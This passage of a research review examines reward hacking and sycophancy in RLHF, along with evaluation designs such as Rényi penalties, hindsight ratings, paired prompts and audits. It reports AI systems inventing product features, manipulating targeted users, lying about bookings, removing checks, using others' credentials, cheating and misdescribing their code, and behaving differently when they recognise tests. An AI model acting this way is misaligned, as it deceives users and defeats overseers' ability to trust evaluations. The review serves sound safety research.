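Even with a bounded reward, a KL penalty does little to stop a model from targeting a few users, because it averages over all conversations. Suppose a model encourages a harmful plan in one answer out of a thousand, and training makes it do so every time. The KL divergence is 6.9 if the model does this to everybody, but the average is only 0.14 if it does this just to the 2% of users who are gameable. A penalty strict enough to prevent this targeting would also block most useful changes.

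*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large changes in probability more heavily. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each answer's probability. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the factor itself, then takes the logarithm. In the once-in-a-trillion example, the Rényi divergence is 13.8 and the KL divergence is 0.02. For targeting 2% of users, the Rényi divergence would be 3.0 instead of 0.14 if calculated over all conversations together.

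In experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, the gold score rose and then fell under a KL penalty but stayed steadier under a Rényi penalty. The researchers made the tails heavy on purpose, so the experiments show that the Rényi penalty works when rewards are heavy-tailed, but they don't show that ordinary reward models have heavy tails.

### When training increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a more specific result about requests in which the user expresses a false belief. They divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. The usual objective weights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, so endorsement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for endorsements than for corrections.

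That average depends heavily on the highest rewards. Suppose half of the starting model's answers endorse the belief and half correct it. Every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten endorsements earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. Corrections therefore average 1 and endorsements 0.3. Training with β = 2 lowers the share of endorsements from 50% to 45%, but β = 1 raises it to 52% and β = 0.5 to 85%. A developer who checked only the lightly trained model (β = 2) would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

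When training is light enough, average reward alone determines whether sycophancy grows or shrinks. A similar theorem covers best-of-n, which weights each answer by its reward percentile, written as a fraction, raised to the power n − 1. With 32 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.73, while one at the 90th has a weight of only 0.04. So sycophancy grows if endorsements are common among the highest-scoring answers, even if most endorsements score badly.

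The paper traces the bias in the reward to the people who compare the answers. If the reward model reproduces their preferences exactly, it gives endorsements a higher average reward whenever the average log-odds of preferring an endorsement to a correction are positive. Raters can choose endorsements most of the time without meeting this condition. For example, if they choose the endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09) and the reward slightly favours correction. With an imperfect reward model, the raters' bias has to exceed a margin that depends on the model's error.

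Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias will be stronger when users rate answers to their own requests. These users may believe a mistake in their request and prefer the answer that repeats it. That would make user ratings riskier than ratings from independent annotators, but the paper doesn't test this.

The paper tests the main prediction. For each factual question that included a user's mistaken belief, the team generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the questions. With best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with n on those questions and decreased on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others, and an overall average may hide both changes.

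### Penalising agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for endorsements and corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty applies. In the example with β = 0.5, λ is 0.86, which brings endorsements back from 85% to 50%. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence. Calculating λ for every request would be impractical, so the authors suggest using a single value for all requests with false beliefs.

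The correction only stops training from adding sycophancy. A model that began by endorsing half of its users' false beliefs will still endorse half of them. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect endorsements reliably, including those the model only hints at. The detector becomes another proxy, and training may exploit its mistakes.

The correction wasn't used to train a model, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's activations, to score each answer for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. In their poem test, with the penalty, sycophancy fell instead of rising as the reward model UltraRM chose from more comments. Choosing from 32 comments, the most they tested, corresponds to only d = 1.6, which is mild optimisation compared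 with reinforcement learning, so the probe may work less well there.

### Stopping early and lowering the weight

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the real goal suffers. In the OpenAI experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

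A developer doesn't have to stop optimizing exactly at the peak. On the best-of-n curve that peaks at d = 2.5, stopping at 1.5 or 3.5 still keeps 84% of the maximum gain. But the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. The developer needs to measure the real goal separately, at least for a sample of models produced during optimization.

A developer who adds several rewards together can also lower the proxy's weight. Halving it has the same effect on that reward as doubling the KL penalty. This slows overoptimisation but doesn't change which answers score highest on the proxy. At Meta, the lower weight on hearts limited the damage, but the model still said goodbye too often.

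A constraint can protect the real goal better than a lower weight on the proxy, because no amount of proxy reward can outweigh it. Examples include the proposal to count hearts only for answers that are already helpful and the rule against increasing sycophancy. However, a constraint is only as good as the measure used to enforce it, and neither of these has had a live test.

### Ensembles and flatter solutions

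A reward-model ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model then gains little. Aouad and colleagues cite studies that found ensembles helpful, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Averaging reward models has a limited benefit because it can't remove errors that all the models share. If users tend to leave hearts on goodbyes, for example, every reward model trained on those hearts will learn to favour goodbyes. In the noise example, suppose half of the error variance comes from shared mistakes in the ratings and half from quirks of the individual reward model. With one model, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Averaging five models raises this to about 1.9, but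 it can't exceed 2 however many models are averaged.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacks often depend on fine details, such as odd formatting that confuses a judge, so small changes to the model cause large changes in reward. Their method penalises this sensitivity, steering training towards solutions where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward.

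In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. As training became steeper, the model began to fool the judge and its true score collapsed. The new penalty prevented this. In tests with reward models trained on preferences, it also had a higher win rate than a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. Replacing the frozen reference model in the KL penalty with a more recent version during training had a similar but weaker effect.

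Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the method avoids flat but wrong solutions. Flattery may be one. Users who enjoy praise will probably like it in many wordings, so the reward hardly changes when the wording does. The method therefore looks more promising against strange tricks than against a warm, agreeable tone.

### Synthetic goals and real users

Most of these experiments used another model, or questions with known answers, in place of the real goal:

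| Study | What the researchers optimised | What represented the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Proxy reward model | Gold reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Proxy reward model | Gold reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Altered or attacked reward model | Gold reward model |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward model, fixed rules or judge model | GPT's preferences or correct mathematics |
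| Shapira and colleagues | Public reward models | Correction of known false beliefs |
| Papadatos and Freedman | Reward model with a sycophancy penalty | GPT-4's comparison of comments |
| Han and colleagues | Heart predictor, with helpfulness and safety | Live hearts and offline helpfulness scores |

Only Han and colleagues tested the trained models on live ratings. Hearts were still rising at the highest of their three weights, so we can't tell from their data where a peak would lie or whether either formula for the gold score describes real users. They also scored helpfulness with a reward model that was used in the training.

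None of the studies in the table optimised a questionnaire score. Panickssery and colleagues did train on questionnaire items, but only once in each direction for each behaviour, which gives too few points to draw a curve. A developer could get enough points by saving models at several stages of training and comparing each model's item score with its behaviour in ordinary tasks.

KL divergence measured on the items themselves would be a poor guide to when to stop training. In the earlier example, training raised the probability of a Yes from 0.30 to 0.95, which gives a KL divergence of 0.96 for that item. More training could raise it to at most log(1/0.30), or about 1.2. The model's other answers could keep changing while this figure barely changes, so the developer would also need to measure KL divergence on ordinary requests.

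## Which evaluation designs hold up once models are trained against them?

A developer training a model on a proxy needs a separate measure of the intended quality to know when to stop, and that measure can also become unreliable. If a team trains on it, or just keeps the models that score well on it, scores will rise partly because the models are better and partly because they fit the measure's flaws. Researchers and companies have tried or proposed several evaluation designs to prevent this. None rules it out, but some make it much harder for a model to score well without being better.

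### Public votes and private variants

A held-out measure plays no part in training or in choosing between candidate models. Using a measure only to choose between models can still spoil it, as the public website Chatbot Arena shows. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

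*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unnamed variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could raise a score, the researchers entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

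LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes the best of many results benefits from this noise. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best would on average score about 20 points too high. More votes shrink the effect, and LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily.

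The winning variant's score includes the luck that helped it win, so the remedy is to measure it again with new votes. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that would require LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to, say, three variants at a time.

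Collecting fresh votes can't correct for voters' bad preferences, such as a preference for flattery, because new voters will probably share them. LMArena said Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and LMArena had to add the publicly released version separately.

Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test meant to predict Arena results, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. But the model improved little on other tasks, so the higher score doesn't reflect a broad gain in ability.

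A developer who trains on users' approval therefore needs a held-out measure of something other than approval, and has to use it sparingly. Even if a separate team keeps the test secret and reports only whether each candidate model passed, repeated submissions make it more likely that a bad model will pass by luck. If each bad model has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is about 40%.

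### When a random sample misses the harm

An average over random conversations can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a model targets 2% of users and harms them in 80% of their conversations, but never harms anyone else. The overall rate of harm is 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6%. A random sample of 200 conversations contains about three harmful ones on average and has about a 4% chance (0.984²⁰⁰) of containing none. If the developer samples 200 conversations with targeted users instead, about 160 will show harm.

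The random sample has a 4% chance of missing every case, and even when it includes some, the developer still has to notice a pattern. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, the random sample will contain about four false alarms along with the three real cases, and a busy reviewer could dismiss all seven. In the targeted sample, the judge would raise about one false alarm for 160 real cases. Random samples are also much worse at finding rarer harms. Only 0.076% of Claude conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs, so a random sample of 200 would contain none of them 86% of the time.

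Developers usually don't know which users a model targets. Williams and colleagues trained models that became manipulative but often did no worse than before on public sycophancy and toxicity tests. They advise inspecting flagged answers to prompts like those used in training, since other prompts may lack the cue that triggers the manipulation. They note that only the company that trained the model can do this, so outside evaluators would need access to the training conversations to repeat the check.

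A developer could also look for the answers whose probability rose the most during training, using the same ratio of probabilities that appears in the KL penalty. This search wouldn't require guessing the cue, but it would also turn up many harmless changes, so someone would still have to read the answers.

### Changing only the user

A paired prompt keeps the request the same and changes only something about the user that shouldn't affect the answer. To measure sycophancy, the developer changes the user's stance and calculates

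gap = P(model endorses the claim | user supports it) − P(model endorses the claim | user opposes it)

A gap of zero means that the user's opinion makes no difference. The developer doesn't need to know whether the claim is true, so the design is useful for judging poems or political arguments. The design also exposes targeting if the pair includes the right cue, as the near-identical messages about drugs did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

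The gap does not detect flattery that everyone receives. A model that praises every poem has a gap of zero, and so does one that never takes a position. The developer therefore needs some questions with known answers and a separate score for helpfulness. The changed detail must also be one that should not affect the answer, since a doctor and a frightened patient may need different answers to the same question about a drug.

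If a developer trained a model to close the gap, the model might learn to ignore the phrase "I think the answer is" but still defer to a user who reveals an opinion over several turns. One safeguard is to train on pairs that use some cues, such as stated opinions, and test on held-out pairs that use others, such as occupations, moods or notes from earlier conversations. Even this might not cover a cue as arbitrary as a liking for red, which worked in the simulated therapy conversations.

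Papadatos and Freedman showed that paired poems can measure the effect of a mild intervention. But the pairs weren't part of the reward, so we don't yet know what would happen if they became the training target.

### Questionnaire items that are harder to fake

Forced-choice items go further than reversed ones by replacing Yes and No with a choice between two statements that people find equally attractive, such as "I point out mistakes" and "I keep confidences". Neither a habit of agreeing nor a preference for nice-sounding answers helps the model choose. A model also can't score high on every trait, because choosing one statement means rejecting the other. But the scores only show which traits are stronger than others within one model, so two models with the same profile may differ in how candid they are.

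These designs remove known biases, but that doesn't make a questionnaire valid. Contreras reversed about half of his direct items, and his questionnaire still gave almost no information about the behaviour people saw.

A model can also learn the scoring key during training. If the more candid statement is always the rewarded answer, a few hundred examples may teach the model to recognise and choose it. Matching the statements for desirability doesn't prevent this, because the reward now depends on candour rather than on sounding nice. GPT-5 could already produce almost any personality score on request, so some models may need little of this training.

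Panickssery and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained a model on two-option questions. For refusal, the training hardly carried over to free-form answers. The options weren't matched for desirability, but matching them would not have forced the model to apply its choices outside those questions.

Yes/no personality questions are more useful as a quick check on a model that hasn't been trained on them. The developer should ask them in a separate conversation from any task, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire still in the model's context can act as an instruction.

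### Tasks that people rate

A developer can avoid self-reports by having people rate a model's replies to realistic requests, as Contreras did. His 20 requests invited a behaviour, such as adding disclaimers, without demanding it. The raters saw some statements in reversed form, so a rater who tended to agree with everything couldn't push all the scores in one direction.

A company could easily afford to collect reliable human ratings for each release, though not for every answer in a training run. Contreras paid 151 people $2.50 per session, or less than $400 in total if each took part once. They produced 906 ratings, with a median of 37 per model. The ratings were noisy, with a reliability of 0.47 for responsiveness, where 1 would mean no noise. By the standard formula for combining ratings, reaching 0.80 would take about 4.5 times as many, or roughly 170 per model.

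Taubenfeld and colleagues had people judge the dilemmas in advance, which kept the cost down. Their judge model only matched each answer to one of two actions and didn't score quality, so a longer or warmer answer gained nothing. In a check of 100 examples, the judge agreed with the researchers every time.

In 15–20% of cases, even some leading models recommended the opposite of what nearly all the people preferred. On dilemmas that divided people evenly, models from different companies still agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. Training on the majority's choice would probably make the models agree even more on these dilemmas, and their scores would improve as a result.

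Human raters can also miss misbehavior. If they read only the chat, they would give a false booking confirmation a good rating, just as users would. Showing them the record of tool calls would expose that lie, but it might not help with a model that talks a user out of a trip, since the advice could be sincere. The requests also have to include the situations in which the model misbehaves, and 20 requests can cover very few of those.

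### Ratings after the outcome is known

Both users and outside raters usually judge an answer by what they expect to happen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives a chatbot an incentive to raise expectations. They propose hindsight feedback, in which the rater learns the outcome before rating the answer. If a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot gains nothing from falsely claiming that a cheaper set has it, because the shopper will find out before rating the chat.

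The researchers tested this with simulated shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features for three products, but the shopper had to ask about some of these details. After the shopper decided, the simulation revealed whether the product met the stated need. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared two such conversations and chose the better one. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons. They measured true utility as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product didn't meet the need, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

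When the researchers trained on ratings given before the outcome, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to invent features. When they trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and for training methods with and without a reward model.

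They then had 200 people try two of the trained chatbots in the shopping task:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People using the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but their ratings right after the chat were no lower than the other chatbot's. An ordinary A/B test on thumbs-up ratings would have scored the two chatbots about equally.

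Hindsight works here because the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues note that a language model can serve as the simulator if its prompt leaves out the conversation. If the prompt included the conversation, the model might simulate a satisfied buyer because the chatbot had promised 8K. They argue that the simulator's mistakes matter less as long as the chatbot can't influence them.

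Simulating outcomes suits shopping because the simulator can check facts about a product, such as whether it has 8K resolution. No similar table of facts exists for advice about leaving a partner, so a simulator would have to guess what happens next. Asking users later what happened could replace the guess, but many wouldn't reply.

A model could still exploit the delay by recommending products whose faults appear after the rating, or by discouraging a purchase so that its claims are never checked. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so such a check would have missed the booking chatbot that talked users out of their trips. Hindsight ratings should therefore also cover what users missed by following the advice.

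### OpenAI's sycophancy score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that changes to training have more effect than changes to the system prompt, which were the company's first remedy for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real use, and made the score a reward in training. OpenAI had lacked this measure when it released the GPT-4o update a few months earlier.

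On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, the main model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users. The main model's score on the fixed prompts fell 64%, so the improvement was at least as large in real conversations, which is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the test prompts.

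The system card doesn't specify whether the same method scored answers in training and in these tests. If it did, some of the improvement could come from flattery that the method doesn't detect. Testing on new conversations can't rule this out, because the method would miss the same flattery there.

The live figures came from a random sample of answers, so they have the same sampling problem. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers were sycophantic, including 1.6% that harmed targeted users. The new model could cut the total by 69%, to 3.1%, without changing any of its answers to those users.

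To measure sycophancy independently, OpenAI could have people rate answers to paired prompts kept out of training, and ask users weeks later whether the advice was sound. Using another company's language model as a grader would help less, because language models may favor the same kinds of answers.

Any such test should also look for the opposite fault, because a model can lower its sycophancy score by becoming discouraging. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The increase may have another cause, but a developer who measured only sycophancy wouldn't have seen it.

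### Audits by another model

A fixed test only covers the situations its writers thought of. An auditing model can try thousands of approaches, follow up on odd answers and read more transcripts than any team of people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gives such auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and invented records without telling the user.

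Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. In another system card, Anthropic lists the audit alongside reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and comparisons made with Petri, a separate auditing tool. Using several methods is useful because their results can disagree. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's own results showed that the model mentioned being tested more often than recent models did, while Petri's showed the opposite.

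Auditors have found failures, which shows that audits can work, but not how many failures they miss. A developer could estimate this by training a model to have a known fault and checking whether auditors find it without being told about it. Targeted manipulation, in which the model manipulates only users who show a particular cue, would be a good fault to use because the auditors would have to discover the cue.

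If a developer trains on an auditor's verdicts, the model can learn the auditor's preferences. Contreras found that judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A model trained to seem less wordy to such judges could write less even where people didn't mind the length. Contreras barred judges from rating models made by their own company, but this can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Such a bias may explain why the judges agreed with the models' self-reports on responsiveness more than people did.

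The judge used by Williams and colleagues put such pressure on the booking chatbot, which replaced its lies with subtler discouragement. Choosing between candidate models by audit score creates the same pressure, but weaker, and some of the top scorer's lead will be luck, as on Chatbot Arena.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these designs except ratings from live use depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as elsewhere. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in tests than elsewhere, though it found no consistent link between this awareness and honesty within individual tests.

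Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures showing that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The figures come from a judge's reading of the model's internal activity, and cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, describes similar findings by Neo Research for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

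One way to measure the effect is with another pair of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model it's in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it rests on one altered line in one task. It may also understate the effect, since the model could have suspected a test even without the extra line.

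Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae describes an OpenAI study that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real sessions.

What the models thought the test was for may explain this. Those that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The latter presumably took the warning for a trick. The study matched test and real cases only roughly, but if it is right, a developer can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for good behaviour under observation.

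Companies are trying to make tests harder to recognise. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it write new final answers to real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. This gives realistic prompts, but the earlier turns still come from the old model, so the method can't show where the new one would have led the conversation. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic builds some tests from real internal transcripts but doesn't think realism alone is enough. OpenAI found that a single inconsistency in a simulated tool's replies can let a model recognise a test.

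Another approach is to interfere with a model's ability to recognise tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its audits and its tests of deception and sycophancy while suppressing internal activity associated with being tested. If the model behaves worse under suppression, the ordinary test was probably too favourable. Unchanged behaviour is less informative, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity.

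Besides recognising tests, some models try to get information about them. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's models did this with the evaluation they were working on during the Hugging Face incident of 2026. Holding out a measure therefore also requires keeping its answers and scoring code where the model can't access them.

### Experts who can block a launch

Before April 2025, OpenAI's experts could comment on a model's manner, but the company had no rule for blocking a release over such concerns. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block releases.

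After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on experts' impressions even when A/B tests looked good, and to publish known limitations with each update. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

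Expert judgment can catch a fault that nobody has yet written a test for, as it did when some testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o. But this is one case, and OpenAI didn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

That rate determines how many good updates a veto would block. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and experts object to 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would block 7 bad ones and 18 good ones. The veto may still be worthwhile, because blocking a good update usually only delays it, while a bad one may reach hundreds of millions of people. But a company under pressure to release will notice the 18 mistakes and may start overruling its experts again.

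Expert evaluators can miss bad behavior too. They may never have the kind of conversation in which a model targets a dependent user, and they can believe a model's false account of what it did. When an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the explanations misdescribed the code.

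Specialists can design the tests as well as try out the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports that responses that fell short of its standards became 65–80% less common, and it added a set of tests for emotional reliance. But once experts' standards are turned into a score, a developer can train on it, so someone who didn't help write the standards should check the result.

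### What researchers have tested under optimisation

Researchers have tried few of these designs on models trained to do well on them. The table separates the designs that supplied a training signal from those used only to examine models.

| Design | Did it supply a training signal? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Yes, with simulated outcomes | Less regret among people in Liang and colleagues' shopping study |
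| Sycophancy score | Yes, for GPT-5 | Lower scores on fixed prompts and in live use, but no independent check reported by OpenAI |
| Model as judge | Yes, as a filter on training data | Mixed results for Williams and colleagues, including a shift to subtler manipulation |
| Two-option questionnaire items | Yes, but not matched for desirability | Uneven effects on free-form answers for Panickssery and colleagues |
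| Paired prompts | No | Detected the effect of Papadatos and Freedman's penalty |
| Fresh votes after selection | No | Removes luck, but not voters' bias |
| Tasks rated by people | No | Used on existing models by Contreras and Taubenfeld and colleagues |
| Expert veto | No | One correct warning, which OpenAI overruled |

Hindsight ratings have the best record as a training target, though only where a simulator could check the facts. The case for matched questionnaire items, tasks rated by people and the expert veto still rests on argument and on results from models that weren't trained against these designs.

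An experiment could compare evaluation designs directly. One team could train several models on user ratings, some of which reward manipulating a small group of users, and give the models to other teams without revealing the cue that identifies the group. Each would use a different design to decide which models are safe to release. The first team could then train against each team's verdicts and repeat the exercise to see which designs still detect the manipulation.
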